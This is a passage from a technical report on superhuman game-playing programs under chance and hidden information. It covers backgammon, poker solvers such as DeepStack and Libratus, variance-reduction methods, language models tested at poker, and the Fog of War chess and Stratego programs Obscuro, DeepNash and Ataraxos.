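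Some evidence supports this. Other researchers later trained a respectable backgammon player by simple hill-climbing, without temporal-difference learning, and concluded that much of the success came from the nature of the game. Strehl also found little benefit from adding exploration when training a modern program. But backgammon differs from chess in other ways, such as checkers moving backwards only when an opponent hits them, and none of these experiments separates the effect of the dice from the effects of those other differences.

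Tesauro warned that in deterministic games, a self-taught program might reach only a narrow range of positions and settle on a terrible strategy that happened to work against itself. He suggested adding randomness artificially. AlphaGo Zero did this in 2017 by adding noise to its move probabilities during self-play. The cyclic attack on KataGo suggests that such noise is not always enough.

### Later backgammon programs

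TD-Gammon never went on sale, but programs based on the same idea soon did. According to Strehl, the commercial program eXtreme Gammon is widely regarded as one of the strongest, and the developers of BGBlitz and Octopus report superhuman strength from self-play. Developers usually train the network with temporal-difference learning first and then refine it on selected positions whose values come from rollouts, as documented for the open-source programs GNU Backgammon and Open Sage.

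PureTD, Strehl's own program, leaves out the second stage. TD-Gammon's training target depended on the next roll. PureTD starts the same way, then switches to targets that average over all 21 possible rolls. This takes more computation per position but removes the luck of the dice from the target. PureTD also learns when to use the doubling cube, which lets a player offer to double the stakes and makes the opponent accept or concede. TD-Gammon and most later programs handled the cube with a separate formula. In money games, PureTD without look-ahead beat GNU Backgammon and Open Sage with one move of look-ahead, and it was at least 3.5 times as fast.

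These comparisons are between programs, and the evidence that the programs surpass people comes largely from rollouts. The match evidence comes from poker, where Libratus beat leading professionals at a game with a shuffled deck, so determinism counts as an assumption that superhuman AI has dropped.

### How many hands it takes

Chance still makes skill hard to measure. Poker players measure winnings in big blinds, the larger of the two forced bets that start a hand. In a million simulated hands of two-player no-limit hold'em, Burch and colleagues found a standard deviation of about 26 chips, or 13 big blinds, per hand. That is 130 times the average gain of 0.1 big blinds per hand for a player who wins 10 per 100 hands, a rate professionals consider immense.

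For an edge of $\delta$ per hand and a standard deviation of $\sigma$, the number of hands at which the edge just reaches the usual 5% significance threshold is

$$n=\left(\frac{1.96\,\sigma}{\delta}\right)^2.$$

| Edge per 100 hands | Counting chips | Correcting for the cards (MIVAT) | AIVAT |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 10 big blinds | 65,000 | 44,000 | 6,300 |
| 5 big blinds | 259,000 | 174,000 | 25,000 |
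| 1 big blind | 6.5 million | 4.4 million | 630,000 |

Even with this many hands, a program with exactly that edge would get a statistically significant result only half the time. Raising that chance to 80% requires about twice as many hands.

In 2015 the program Claudico lost to four professionals by just over 9 big blinds per 100 hands. Burch and colleagues note that after 80,000 hands over seven days, the result was still on the edge of statistical significance. The formula agrees with this, since with a standard deviation of 13 big blinds per hand, the loss is about 1.96 standard errors, almost exactly the threshold.

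MIVAT, the older method in the table, reduces the noise by correcting for luck in the cards. Suppose the next card has a one-in-four chance of making a player's position worth +20 chips, and otherwise makes it worth −4. Before the card arrives, the position is worth +2 on average. If the good card comes, MIVAT subtracts 18 chips from the player's final result, and if it doesn't, MIVAT adds 6. These corrections average zero, so they don't favour either player. They would still average zero if the estimates of +20 and −4 were wrong, but bad estimates would remove less of the luck.

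AIVAT (action-informed value assessment tool) does the same for the program's own random choices. Good poker requires randomising, so a program can be lucky in which action it picks. Because the researchers know the program's strategy, they can treat its choices like chance moves. AIVAT also averages over all the private cards the program might have held given its actions. The opponent couldn't see those cards and would have acted the same way, so one real hand gives information about many hypothetical ones. In the hold'em experiment, AIVAT cut the standard deviation from 26 chips to 8, which reduced the number of hands needed by a factor of about ten. *Search in Imperfect Information Games* (2021) reports that it worked even better in the evaluation of DeepStack, another poker program.

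Such a correction can reverse the apparent result of a match. Pluribus, a program for six-player poker, played 10,000 hands against professionals. Kim and Sandholm (2026), in *Heuristic Pathologies and Further Variance Reduction via Uncertainty Propagation*, report that its raw result was a loss of 7 big blinds per 100 hands, with a standard error of 8.8. After correction with AIVAT, the result was a win of 4.8, with a standard error of 2.5. The evidence that Pluribus was better than its opponents therefore depends on the correction. The corrected result passes a one-sided significance test but falls just short of the usual two-sided threshold.

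The correction is fair only if researchers fix the value estimates before seeing the hands. Kim and Sandholm deliberately chose estimates after seeing the Pluribus hands. One set showed all 14 players, including Pluribus, winning more than 200 big blinds per 100 hands, which is impossible in a zero-sum game. With other sets, they could "prove" that any given player had won, or that the same player had lost, with absurdly high statistical significance. They stress that the original Pluribus analysis was correct, and they know of no published evaluation that broke this rule.

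They also propose giving less weight to hands with uncertain value estimates, which reduced the number of hands needed by 43% compared with the unweighted version of their method. The unweighted version was noisier than simply counting chips, so the saving compared with counting chips is smaller, about 27%.

### Known odds and unknown odds

All these methods require the probability of each outcome, whether they average over 21 rolls or correct for a lucky card. In backgammon, poker and mahjong, the dice, cards and tiles fix those probabilities, so the programmer can write them down.

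A program can also learn the odds from experience. DeepMind's Stochastic MuZero uses a fixed set of codes to stand for possible chance outcomes. Its network predicts which code will come next, and its search averages over those predictions. *On Reinforcement Learning for the Game of 2048* (2022) reports that on this one-player puzzle, where a new tile appears at random after every move, the program averaged about 510,000 points, similar to other learning programs. In backgammon, according to Strehl, it matched an AlphaZero-style program that planned with a true simulator.

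A program that isn't told the odds is therefore at only a small disadvantage when the odds stay constant and it can practice without limit. Estimating the probability of a double six to within a tenth of its true value takes about 13,000 rolls, or roughly 250 games of self-play. For an event with a one-in-a-million chance, the same precision takes about 380 million trials. If the odds change during play, old trials can mislead, and if an outcome has never occurred, counting can't show how likely it is. Neither problem arises in these games. Tesauro saw a related problem in applying the method to financial trading, where a program might have only a fixed amount of historical data to learn from.

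## Dropping perfect information: two-player poker

A chess program can find the best move from the current board alone, but even a very fast poker program can't do the equivalent, because the right play with one hand depends on what the same player would have done with other hands. No program beat the best human players at no-limit poker until January 2017, nearly 20 years after Deep Blue.

The game was two-player no-limit Texas hold'em. Each player gets two private cards, and five public cards appear on the table in three stages. Players bet before the first stage and after each one. A player can fold and lose the pot, call by matching the opponent's bet, or raise it. If neither player folds, the stronger five-card hand wins. In the version researchers use, both players start every hand with 200 big blinds. This game has more than $10^{160}$ decision points, which makes it similar in size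 to Go.

### Why a position has no fixed value

*Depth-Limited Solving for Imperfect-Information Games* (Brown, Sandholm and Amos, 2018) illustrates the problem with a modified rock-paper-scissors. The winner gets two points instead of one if either player chose scissors. Alice chooses first, in secret, and then Bob chooses. The table gives Alice's score.

| Alice's choice | Bob plays rock | Bob plays paper | Bob plays scissors |
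|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Rock | 0 | −1 | +2 |
| Paper | +1 | 0 | −2 |
| Scissors | −2 | +2 | 0 |

If Alice plays rock, paper and scissors with probabilities $r$, $p$ and $s$, her average score is $p-2s$ against rock, $2s-r$ against paper and $2r-2p$ against scissors. All three scores are at least zero only when $r=p=2s$, which means playing rock 40% of the time, paper 40% and scissors 20%. The same mix is best for Bob.

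Now suppose Alice searches as a chess program would, looking one move ahead and using the equilibrium value of each position she reaches. If she plays rock, her expected score against Bob's mix is $0.4(0)+0.4(-1)+0.2(2)=0$. Paper and scissors are also worth 0. The search therefore can't rule out always playing rock, which loses a point every game to an opponent who always plays paper. Even playing each option a third of the time loses a third of a point per game, on average, to an opponent who always plays rock.

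The three zeros are correct only if Bob keeps playing his 40/40/20 mix, and he has no reason to once Alice stops playing hers. In chess, the opponent sees the move before replying, so one number can describe the resulting position. Here Bob's best reply depends on how often Alice makes each choice, including the ones she didn't make this time.

### Why good players bluff

A small poker game shows why players bluff. Alice and Bob each put one chip in the pot. Alice then gets a hand that is equally likely to be a sure winner or a sure loser, and only she knows which. With the winning hand, she always bets one more chip. With the losing hand, she can give up and lose her chip, or bluff by making the same bet. If she bets, Bob can call or fold.

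If Alice never bluffs, Bob folds whenever she bets, and she breaks even. If she always bluffs, Bob always calls, and she breaks even again. If she instead bluffs with a third of her losing hands, three-quarters of her bets are made with winning hands, and Bob loses one chip on average whether he calls or folds. Bob should call two-thirds of the time. A bluff then wins one chip a third of the time and loses two chips the rest of the time, for an average of −1, the same as giving up. With these strategies, Alice wins a third of a chip per game on average. Bluffing earns her no more than giving up her losing hands would, but it makes Bob call often enough for her winning hands to earn more.

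The same game shows why a program can't solve a subgame, the part of a game that remains from some point on, in isolation. Suppose giving up cost Alice only half a chip. The game after she bets is unchanged, but Bob should now call only half the time, because a bluff has to be worth −0.5 to her instead of −1. Bob's correct play after a bet therefore depends on the value of a choice Alice has already passed up.

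### Counterfactual regret minimization

Most strong poker programs find their strategies with counterfactual regret minimization (CFR), which Martin Zinkevich and colleagues introduced in 2007. It is a form of self-play in which the program keeps a running score for every action in every information set. The score, called regret, is how much better the program would have done by always taking that action instead of following its strategy:

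$$R^T(I,a)=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left[v^t(I,a)-\sum_{a'}\sigma^t(I,a')\,v^t(I,a')\right].$$

Here $\sigma^t(I,a)$ is the probability of action $a$ in information set $I$ in round $t$. The counterfactual value $v^t(I,a)$ is the average payoff from that action, weighted by the probability that chance and the opponent would bring the game to $I$ if the player were trying to get there. In the next round, the program plays each action in proportion to its positive regret:

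$$\sigma^{T+1}(I,a)=\frac{\max(R^T(I,a),0)}{\sum_{a'}\max(R^T(I,a'),0)}.$$

If no action has positive regret, it plays them all equally often.

In the bluffing game, only two decisions need learning: whether Alice bluffs with a losing hand, and whether Bob calls.

1. Both start at 50%. A bluff wins one chip or loses two with equal probability, so it averages −0.5. Alice has a losing hand half the time, which makes the counterfactual value −0.25. Giving up is worth −0.5 by the same weighting, and her current mix is worth −0.375. Her regret is therefore +0.125 for bluffing and −0.125 for giving up. Bob's regrets happen to be the same for calling and folding.
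2. Only bluffing and calling have positive regret, so Alice now always bluffs and Bob always calls. This is bad for Alice, and her total regret for giving up rises to +0.375.
3. Alice's positive regrets are 0.125 for bluffing and 0.375 for giving up, so she bluffs a quarter of the time. Bob still always calls.

| Round | Alice bluffs | Bob calls | Total regret: bluff | Give up | Call | Fold |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
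| 1 | 50% | 50% | +0.125 | −0.125 | +0.125 | −0.125 |
| 2 | 100% | 100% | +0.125 | +0.375 | +0.125 | −1.125 |
| 3 | 25% | 100% | −0.250 | +0.500 | +0.125 | −1.000 |

The strategies keep swinging, and in round 4 Alice stops bluffing. But in a two-player zero-sum game, the players' average strategies over all rounds approach an equilibrium. After three rounds, the averages are 58% for bluffing and 83% for calling. After ten, they are 24% and 57%, closer to the correct 33% and 67%. The guaranteed upper bound on the error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of rounds, so halving the bound takes four times as many rounds.

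An improved version, CFR+, essentially solved two-player limit hold'em in 2015, a game with fixed bet sizes and about $10^{13}$ decision points. No-limit hold'em is far too large to go through even once, so programmers solved a smaller game, called an abstraction, which treated similar hands as identical and allowed only a few bet sizes. If the opponent bet $101, the program might treat it as $100.

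This left serious weaknesses. *DeepStack* (Moravčík, Schmid and colleagues, 2017) reports a test in which a simple attacker knew the exact probabilities behind a program's play. The attacker won between 330 and 468 big blinds per 100 hands from three leading programs of this kind, while a player who folds every hand loses only 75.

### DeepStack

DeepStack, mainly the work of researchers at the University of Alberta and two universities in Prague, brought search during play to no-limit poker. Before each action, it computes a new strategy for the next part of the hand, uses it once and discards it. It avoids the problem in the rock-paper-scissors example by keeping two lists. One is its own range, the probability that it would hold each possible pair of cards given how it has played. The other records how much the opponent could expect to win with each possible pair.

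The bluffing game shows why such lists are enough. Suppose Bob has forgotten his strategy by the time Alice bets, but remembers that it limited her to −1 with a losing hand and $+5/3$ with a winning one. Bluffing becomes worth more than −1 if he calls less than two-thirds of the time, and her winning hands earn more than $5/3$ if he calls more often. He can therefore work out that he should call exactly two-thirds of the time without solving the whole game again.

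DeepStack runs CFR on a small tree that usually stops at the end of the current betting round and includes only a few bet sizes. A neural network estimates the value of play beyond that point. A chess network takes a position and returns one value, but DeepStack's network takes both players' ranges, the public cards and the size of the pot, and returns a value for every hand each player might hold. CFR changes the ranges on every iteration, so the program must run the network again each time. The trees have about 10 million decision points, and a single gaming graphics card could solve one in under five seconds.

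To train the main network, the team generated 10 million random poker situations and solved them, which took over 175 core-years, or about 1.5 million hours on a single processor core. Another network, for an earlier stage of the hand, took half a GPU-year.

In November and December 2016, 33 professionals from 17 countries played 44,852 hands against DeepStack. It won 49.2 big blinds per 100 hands, with a 95% margin of error of 22. Correcting for luck with AIVAT put its win rate at 48.6, with a margin of error of 4. Professionals consider a win rate of 5 sizable. Martin Sturc, who placed first among the professionals, finished about 51 big blinds per 100 hands ahead in chips, but after the same correction he was an estimated 7 behind, a deficit too small to be statistically significant.

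Only 11 players completed the requested 3,000 hands, and DeepStack beat 10 of them by a significant margin. Only the top three finishers won prizes, which may have encouraged players who were behind to gamble or stop. DeepStack showed that a program could beat professionals, but these players weren't specialists in the two-player game, so it hadn't faced the best available opponents.

DeepStack did much better than earlier programs in the attack test. The attacker lost at least 35 big blinds per 100 hands under every setting. That doesn't prove DeepStack had no weaknesses, because the attacker chose its actions assuming that nobody would bet again in that hand.

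### Libratus

*Superhuman AI for heads-up no-limit poker* (Brown and Sandholm, *Science*, 2018) describes Libratus, a program with three parts that played against specialists in the game.

The first is the blueprint, a strategy computed in advance. Libratus used a version of CFR that samples hands instead of going through the whole game. This version also often skips actions with very negative regret, which made it about three times as fast. The abstraction was detailed in the first two betting rounds and coarse later. In the final round, it sorted 2.4 billion possible card combinations into 1.25 million groups.

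The second part computed a better strategy during play. From the third betting round on, Libratus solved the rest of the hand in detail, without grouping cards. When solving, it usually let the imagined opponent either play on or take what their hand was worth under the blueprint. This forced the new strategy to be about as good as the blueprint against every hand the opponent might hold. If the opponent chose an unexpected bet size, Libratus solved the rest of the hand again with that bet included.

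In a test on a smaller game, solving the end of the game on the assumption that the opponent would follow the blueprint raised exploitability from 4.1 to 39.7 big blinds per 100 hands, while Libratus's safer method lowered it to 1.0. The riskier method did better in another small game, though, and Libratus itself used it once per hand, on first reaching the third round. In a separate small-game test, solving again after unexpected bets, instead of rounding them to a familiar size, lowered exploitability from 146.5 to 11.9.

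The third part repaired the blueprint overnight. In the early betting rounds, Libratus still rounded unfamiliar bets, so its opponents could look for sizes it handled badly. After each day's play, it picked three first-round bet sizes that the humans used often and that were far from any in the blueprint, and a supercomputer worked out responses by morning. The program mostly avoided trying to exploit the players' habits, because that would have let them exploit it in return. It used their bets to decide which gaps to fill, and the new responses would work against other opponents too.

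The match took place at a Pittsburgh casino in January 2017. Jason Les, Dong Kim, Daniel McAulay and Jimmy Chou, all leading specialists in the two-player game, played 120,000 hands against Libratus over 20 days for shares of a $200,000 prize pool. Carnegie Mellon University's *Carnegie Mellon Artificial Intelligence Beats Top Poker Pros* reports a final lead of $1,766,250 in chips for Libratus. At $100 per big blind, that is 14.7 big blinds per 100 hands, with a margin of error of 7.7 according to Brown and colleagues. If the hands are independent, the chance of such a result between equal players is about 0.0002. Libratus also beat each of the four players individually.

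This report counts perfect information as dropped because of this match. Brown and Sandholm didn't release Libratus's code, because people play this form of poker for money. Wang and colleagues trained an attacker against KataGo, but outsiders can't do the same against Libratus without the code, and its exploitability in the full game remains unknown.

Search during play seems to have been essential. The blueprint alone lost to Baby Tartanian8, the best earlier program, by 0.8 big blinds per 100 hands, with a margin of error of 1.5. The full program beat it by 6.3, with a margin of error of 2.8.

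Brown and Sandholm report in *Libratus* that the project used about 25 million core-hours. Experiments and evaluation took 13 million, the blueprint 6 million, and search during play and the overnight repairs about 3 million each.

### What poker still made easy

Two-player Texas hold'em has little hidden information. One player can hold any of 1,326 pairs of private cards, which leaves 1,225 possible pairs for the other, so there are at most $1{,}326\times1{,}225=1{,}624{,}350$ combinations. With so few hands, DeepStack could give each one a probability and a value. In games such as Stratego, far more possibilities remain hidden, too many for any program to list.

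Every action is also public, so when a player raises, a program can recalculate the probability of each hand that player might hold. The players' private cards are the only hidden information. The program doesn't need to remember the full betting history, because the ranges, public cards and pot contain everything it needs to continue.

Hands are also short, with only four betting rounds, and Libratus could solve the rest of the hand from the third round on. The research version resets both players' chips after each hand, so losing one hand never affects the next. Because the game has two players and zero-sum scoring, an equilibrium strategy keeps its worst-case guarantee, which Pluribus, the six-player program, didn't have.

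### Cheaper programs

The computing resources required fell quickly. Baby Tartanian8 had taken about 2 million core-hours and 18 TB. In 2018 Brown and colleagues introduced Modicum, which took 700 core-hours to prepare, about a week on a four-core computer, and played at human speed on four cores with 16 GB of memory.

Modicum saved computation mainly by limiting how far ahead it searched. At the edge of the search, it let the opponent choose among several strategies for the rest of the hand, instead of giving each position a single value. In the second betting round, these strategies were the blueprint and versions of it that folded, called or raised more often. In the rock-paper-scissors example, letting Bob choose between always playing rock, always paper and always scissors would lead Alice to the 40/40/20 mix.

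| Version of Modicum | Against Baby Tartanian8 | Against Slumbot |
|---|---:|---:|
| Blueprint only | −5.7 ± 1.3 | −1.1 ± 0.8 |
| Search with one value per position | −1.0 ± 0.8 | −0.1 ± 1.5 |
| Search with several values | +0.6 ± 0.5 | +1.1 ± 0.9 |

The results are in big blinds per 100 hands. Slumbot won the last Annual Computer Poker Competition, in 2018. Modicum never played top humans, and Brown and colleagues thought it was probably weaker than Libratus. It therefore shows that strong poker had come to need little computing power, but doesn't quite show this for superhuman poker.

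Players can now study with such programs. GTO Wizard, a commercial training service, has one that beat Slumbot in 2022 by 19.4 big blinds per 100 hands over 150,000 hands, with a margin of error of 4.1. Provost, Ilenic and colleagues, who work for the company, call it superhuman in *GTO Wizard Benchmark* (2026). The size of the win makes that plausible, but results against other programs are indirect evidence. Moravčík and colleagues mention two older programs that played almost evenly against each other, although one was much more exploitable.

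### Language models at the poker table

General language models, such as GPT and Claude, are trained on a great deal of writing about poker strategy but usually not trained specifically to play it. In March 2026, Provost and colleagues had 14 of them play 5,000 hands each, without tools, against GTO Wizard's program. All of them lost. The best model, GPT-5.3, lost 16 big blinds per 100 hands. GPT-4, from 2023, lost 136, about twice as much as a player who folded at every opportunity.

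That is close to what the human specialists lost to Libratus, but it doesn't put GPT-5.3 on their level. GTO Wizard's program doesn't adapt to its opponents, so it profits from outright mistakes but not from predictable play. GPT-5.3 was predictable because it re-raised only with its very best hands, and an attentive human could fold in response. It also misread its own cards about 2% of the time, for example by treating two cards of different suits as the same suit. Its 5,000 hands cost about $1,041 and took 446 hours, or over five minutes per hand, compared with an average of seven seconds for DeepStack.

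*How Far Are LLMs from Professional Poker Players?* (2026) found that models reasoned one way and then acted another. Li, Wang and Huang (2026), in *PokerSkill*, tried to correct this with advice written by experienced players. Ordinary software identifies the situation, picks the relevant advice and limits the model to reasonable actions. This cut GPT-5.5's losses to GTO Wizard's program from 13.2 to 5.7 big blinds per 100 hands, with a margin of error of about 2 on the second figure. Slumbot had lost 19.4 per 100 hands to the same program.

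PokerSkill uses no solver during play, but much of the strategy in its written advice comes from studying solvers, and its tables give approximate equilibrium frequencies for the opening bets. Some of the improvement therefore comes from the older method. Even so, a general model with written advice now loses to a near-equilibrium program by only slightly more than the 5 big blinds that strong professionals typically win from their opponents.

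Other tests set language models against each other. *Game Arena* (Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues, 2026) ran 900,000 hands between ten models, dealing every sequence of cards twice with the seats swapped to reduce the effect of luck. By November, *Schedule, Rank, Profile* (Plomecka, Yan and colleagues, 2026) had included two-player no-limit hold'em among the ten games of a ranking designed to add new models as they appear. Matches between language models show which is stronger, but not how close any of them is to a top human or a specialised poker program.

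Small tournaments are even less informative. *Poker Arena* (2026) compared seven models over 1,000 hands. Claude won the most chips but ranked fifth on the average of nine measures of skill, where Grok ranked first. Luck could easily explain the chip rankings over so few hands.

Language models can also help build the specialised programs. *Abstraction Agent* (2026) used them to suggest which features of a hand matter when a solver groups similar cards. In two late-stage poker situations, the resulting groups cut exploitability by up to 62% compared with groups based on a standard measure of hand strength. The solver still computed the strategy, including how often to bluff.

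## Hidden armies: Stratego and Fog of War chess

DeepStack and Libratus could consider every hand a poker player might hold. Fog of War chess and Stratego hide whole armies, which have far too many possible arrangements for a program to consider them all. Programs have nevertheless beaten the best human players at both games. The program that won at Fog of War chess searches much as the poker programs did, but ignores most of what the players might believe about each other. A large effort by DeepMind in 2022 failed to master Stratego, but in 2025 a much cheaper program that guesses the hidden pieces beat the game's leading player.

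### Common knowledge

Suppose Alice and Bob each draw a card from a deck of three, numbered 1 to 3, and Alice gets the 1. Her information set contains two deals, because Bob has either the 2 or the 3. To predict how Bob would bet with the 3, she has to consider that he would think she has the 1 or the 2. To work out how he would expect her to play the 2, she has to consider that if she held it, she would think he might have the 1. So deals in which Bob holds the 1 affect her calculation, even though she holds that card.

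All six possible deals are linked in this way, and together they form the common-knowledge set. This is the smallest set of positions such that everyone knows the true position is in it, everyone knows that everyone knows this, and so on without end. It contains the true position, every position that either player couldn't tell apart from it, every position that either player couldn't tell apart from one of those, and so on until there are no new positions to add.

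Most search methods for games with hidden information have to consider this whole set, because changing the strategy in one part of it can change the best play in another. In two-player hold'em, the set contains only about 1.6 million combinations of hands, and poker programs can use shortcuts that make the amount of computation depend on the much smaller number of hands one player might hold.

Zhang and Sandholm show how much larger the set can be in Fog of War chess. Suppose both sides advance all eight pawns two squares, so that the pawns block each other, and then shuffle their other pieces around the three rows behind. Each player has 24 squares to use, 12 light and 12 dark. One bishop must be on a light square and the other on a dark one, and the remaining six pieces can occupy any of the 22 squares left. The number of arrangements is

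$$12\times12\times\frac{22\times21\times20\times19\times18\times17}{2\times2}\approx1.9\times10^9,$$

where the division allows for two identical knights and two identical rooks. The opponent can't tell these arrangements apart, so a single information set can contain about $10^9$ positions. Because both armies can be arranged this way, the common-knowledge set contains about $4\times10^{18}$.

Real games rarely get near these numbers because players work hard to find out where the enemy pieces are. But even in short games, the links between positions spread quickly. Zhang and Sandholm give two positions, each after only two moves by each side, that have almost nothing in common. A chain of nine steps connects them, each leading from one position to another that one of the players couldn't rule out. A program computing the full common-knowledge set for either position would therefore have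 to find the other.

Stratego hides more still. Each player secretly arranges 40 pieces on 40 squares, and then the players take turns moving one piece at a time. A piece's rank usually stays hidden until it fights another piece, when the lower-ranked one leaves the board. Capturing the enemy Flag wins the game. There are eight Scouts, six Bombs, five Miners and smaller numbers of other pieces, which gives each player

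$$\frac{40!}{8!\,6!\,5!\,(4!)^3\,3!\,2!}\approx1.4\times10^{33}$$

possible setups. A billion computers that each checked a billion setups per second would need about 45 million years to go through them once.

### Obscuro

In Fog of War chess nobody announces check, and the game ends when someone captures a king. A player whose pawn is blocked knows that something is in front of it, but usually not what. Randomising moves matters a great deal, because if Black could predict every White move, Black would know where all the white pieces were, while White would still have only partial information about Black's.

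Obscuro, which Zhang and Sandholm introduced in 2025, chooses each move in five steps.

1. It updates a list of every position consistent with what it has seen so far. Over 1,000 test games the list had 17,264 positions on average, and it usually stays below a million.
2. It samples a few hundred of these positions and combines them with the useful part of its search from the previous move. For a newly sampled position, it cautiously assumes that the opponent can see everything.
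3. It keeps the positions it considers possible, along with those the opponent might consider possible in any of them. It discards the rest.
4. It runs a faster relative of counterfactual regret minimization to find an approximate equilibrium for this small game, while other parts of the program extend the tree along lines the players might follow.
5. When time runs out, it picks at random from at most three of the moves its strategy favours. If it isn't confident that the strategy is safe, it simply plays the most probable move.

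The third step makes the search feasible. In the three-card game, Alice would keep the two deals in which she holds the 1, and the two that Bob might be imagining, in which she holds the 3 against his 2 or the 2 against his 3. She would drop the two deals in which Bob holds the 1. This removes only a third of the deals, but in Fog of War chess it can remove nearly all of the possible positions, and Obscuro never computes the common-knowledge set.

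Because the program still considers what the opponent might believe, it can bluff. In one game, a white bishop captured a defended black piece. White's queen wasn't protecting the bishop, but Black couldn't tell, and recapturing would have risked Black's own queen.

Nothing guarantees that the discarded positions are irrelevant. Zhang and Sandholm had earlier constructed a game in which a closely related shortcut makes a strategy worse. They defend the method mainly by pointing to its results.

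Obscuro first played 117 games against people rated 1450 to 2006 on chess.com, the main site for Fog of War chess. Zhang and Sandholm excluded 17 games for reasons such as disconnections and opponents who lost on purpose, and Obscuro won 97 of the remaining 100. They then invited the top-ranked player, rated 2318, to play 20 games over two days. The player had a night to study the first ten games, and lost the match 16–4. That margin is too large to be luck, so Obscuro is superhuman at the fast time limit people normally use for this game.

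In one of its wins against the top player, Obscuro had been losing. It moved its queen along the edge of the board to the far corner, leaving its own king exposed, and then captured the black king. If Black had been able to see the queen, Black could easily have stopped the attack or attacked the white king first.

Zhang and Sandholm also removed parts of the program and had the full version play each reduced version. A score of 50% would mean the removal made no difference.

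| Change to Obscuro | Full version's score |
|---|---:|
| Much simpler evaluation of positions | 81.9% |
| No limit of three moves when randomising | 70.2% |
| Old plans kept for positions Obscuro has ruled out but the opponent hasn't | 58.0% |
| Both players explore while the tree grows | 53.3% |
| All the opponent's possible situations get equal weight | 53.3% |

The limit on randomising helped because the computed strategy keeps shifting during a short search, and many of its less likely moves are errors that a longer search would have removed. The third row is about bluffing. Obscuro can rule out certain positions, but it has to keep revising what it would do in them because the opponent still takes them into account.

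Obscuro ran on a desktop computer with a six-core processor and needed no training of its own. It borrowed its evaluation function from Stockfish 14, which scores each position as if both players could see the whole board. A version that counted only the value of the pieces and the number of visible squares scored 18.1% against the full program. The table therefore doesn't fully support Zhang and Sandholm's claim that their result demonstrates the power of search alone. The same version scored 55.0% over 10,000 games against the best earlier Fog of War program, so the new search was an improvement even without Stockfish's evaluation function.

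Neither the list of positions nor the borrowed evaluation would work in Stratego. No computer could store $10^{33}$ setups, and Stratego has no equivalent of Stockfish that could score a position once the pieces were revealed.

### DeepNash

DeepNash, DeepMind's program for Stratego, avoided the problem by learning without search (Perolat, de Vylder and colleagues, 2022, *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*). It doesn't try to calculate what the hidden pieces are. Its neural network takes in the visible facts and the last 40 moves, and returns a probability for each action. The paper gives $10^{66}$ as the number of possible setups for each player, but that is roughly the number for both players combined.

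Strategies learned this way can keep swinging, as they did in the bluffing game. Counterfactual regret minimization relies on their average, but computing that average with neural networks requires either storing many old networks or training another one to imitate it.

DeepNash uses regularised Nash dynamics, a method that makes the current strategy settle down instead. It has three steps.

The first step changes the scoring. The program starts with a reference policy, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, and pays a player who takes action $a$

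$$r'(a)=r(a)-\eta\log\frac{\pi(a)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a)}.$$

Here $r(a)$ is the ordinary score for action $a$, $\pi(a)$ is how often the player now chooses it, and $\eta$ sets the strength of the adjustment. The adjustment lowers the player's score for an action chosen more often than under the reference policy and raises it for one chosen less often. The opponent receives the same adjustment with the opposite sign, so the game remains zero-sum.

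In the second step, the program plays this altered game against itself. It raises the probability of actions that do better than average and lowers that of the others, until the strategies stop changing. The change to the game guarantees that they will settle, though usually not at an equilibrium of the original game.

The third step makes the resulting strategies the new reference policy, and the process repeats. Perolat and colleagues illustrate the process with matching pennies, in which Alice and Bob each show heads or tails. Alice wins a point if the coins match, and Bob wins if they don't. In equilibrium, both choose each side half the time. The example uses $\eta=0.2$ and a reference policy in which both players almost always choose heads.

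| Round | Alice plays heads | Bob plays heads |
|---|---:|---:|
| Starting reference | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| 1 | 90% | 26% |
| 2 | 47% | 39% |
| 3 | 48% | 50% |

After a fourth round, both are within half a percentage point of 50%. A larger $\eta$ makes each round settle faster but holds the players closer to the old reference policy, so the players may need more rounds.

This process has been proven to reach an equilibrium in small games. DeepNash could only approximate the process, using a network that learned both how to set up the pieces and how to move them. Training ran for 7.21 million steps of 768 games each, about 5.5 billion games in total.

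The network still gave every legal move some probability, including terrible ones, and this weakness was worse in long games. A program that blunders on one move in 1,000 has a 63% chance of blundering at least once in 1,000 moves, so an opponent could make harmless moves and wait for a blunder. The team therefore had DeepNash discard any move with a probability below 3%.

DeepNash learned its main strategy from scratch, but the version that played people also contained some human knowledge of Stratego, in rules its developers added by hand. One rule checked two steps ahead for obvious mistakes, and intervened on fewer than 1.5% of turns in the games against people. Another concerned the Spy, the only lower-ranked piece that can capture the Marshal, the highest-ranked piece. The rule assumed that a Spy would attack a known Marshal, so if a piece had passed up that chance, the program ruled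 it out as the Spy. Vincent de Boer, a three-time world champion and a co-author of the paper, helped find weaknesses during development.

DeepNash used tactics that strong players recognise. In one game it had lost two high-ranking pieces and its opponent had lost none that ranked as high, but it had found out where many of the opponent's best pieces were while revealing almost nothing about its own. It estimated its chance of winning at about 70%, and won. In another game it chased an enemy Colonel with a low-ranking Scout, as if the Scout were the Marshal. The opponent tried to ambush the Scout with the Spy and lost the Spy.

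### Why DeepNash was not superhuman

DeepNash played its 50 ranked games in April 2022 on Gravon, a website for board games. Its 42 wins put it third in both the site's 2022 and all-time rankings. In DeepMind's announcement, *Mastering Stratego, the classic game of imperfect information*, Perolat, De Vylder and colleagues (2022) said that the game had been mastered, but there and in their paper they claimed only the level of a human expert.

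Even that ranking should be interpreted with some care. Perolat and colleagues describe Gravon as by far the largest online platform for Stratego, with some of the strongest players. But Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues write in *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (2025) that most players had moved elsewhere by the time DeepNash played there, and that the site's final ranking for 2022 listed only 25. DeepNash's opponents also didn't know that they were playing a program, or that its strategy was fixed, so they had no reason to look for a weakness and keep exploiting it.

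The most telling evidence comes from the 2023 Stratego World Championship and doesn't depend on the view of Gravon held by Sokota and colleagues, who were presenting a rival program. DeepNash played demonstration games there against attendees and won 19 of 28, but it lost to most of the highest-ranked players it met, including Pim Niemeijer, the player with the most titles in the game's history.

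### Ataraxos

Sokota and colleagues released a preprint about their program, Ataraxos, in November 2025. *Nature* published the work on 30 September 2026 (Zewe, 2026, *This game-playing AI is the new champ at Stratego*). Ataraxos brought back search during play, without listing the hidden setups or working out what is common knowledge.

The Stratego program divides the game among three neural networks. A setup network places the 40 pieces one square at a time. A move network gives each legal move a probability and estimates who will win. These two networks learn together from the results of the same games. When the team replaced the learned setups with random ones, the move network became much weaker, partly because it learned to predict the wrong pieces in the wrong places.

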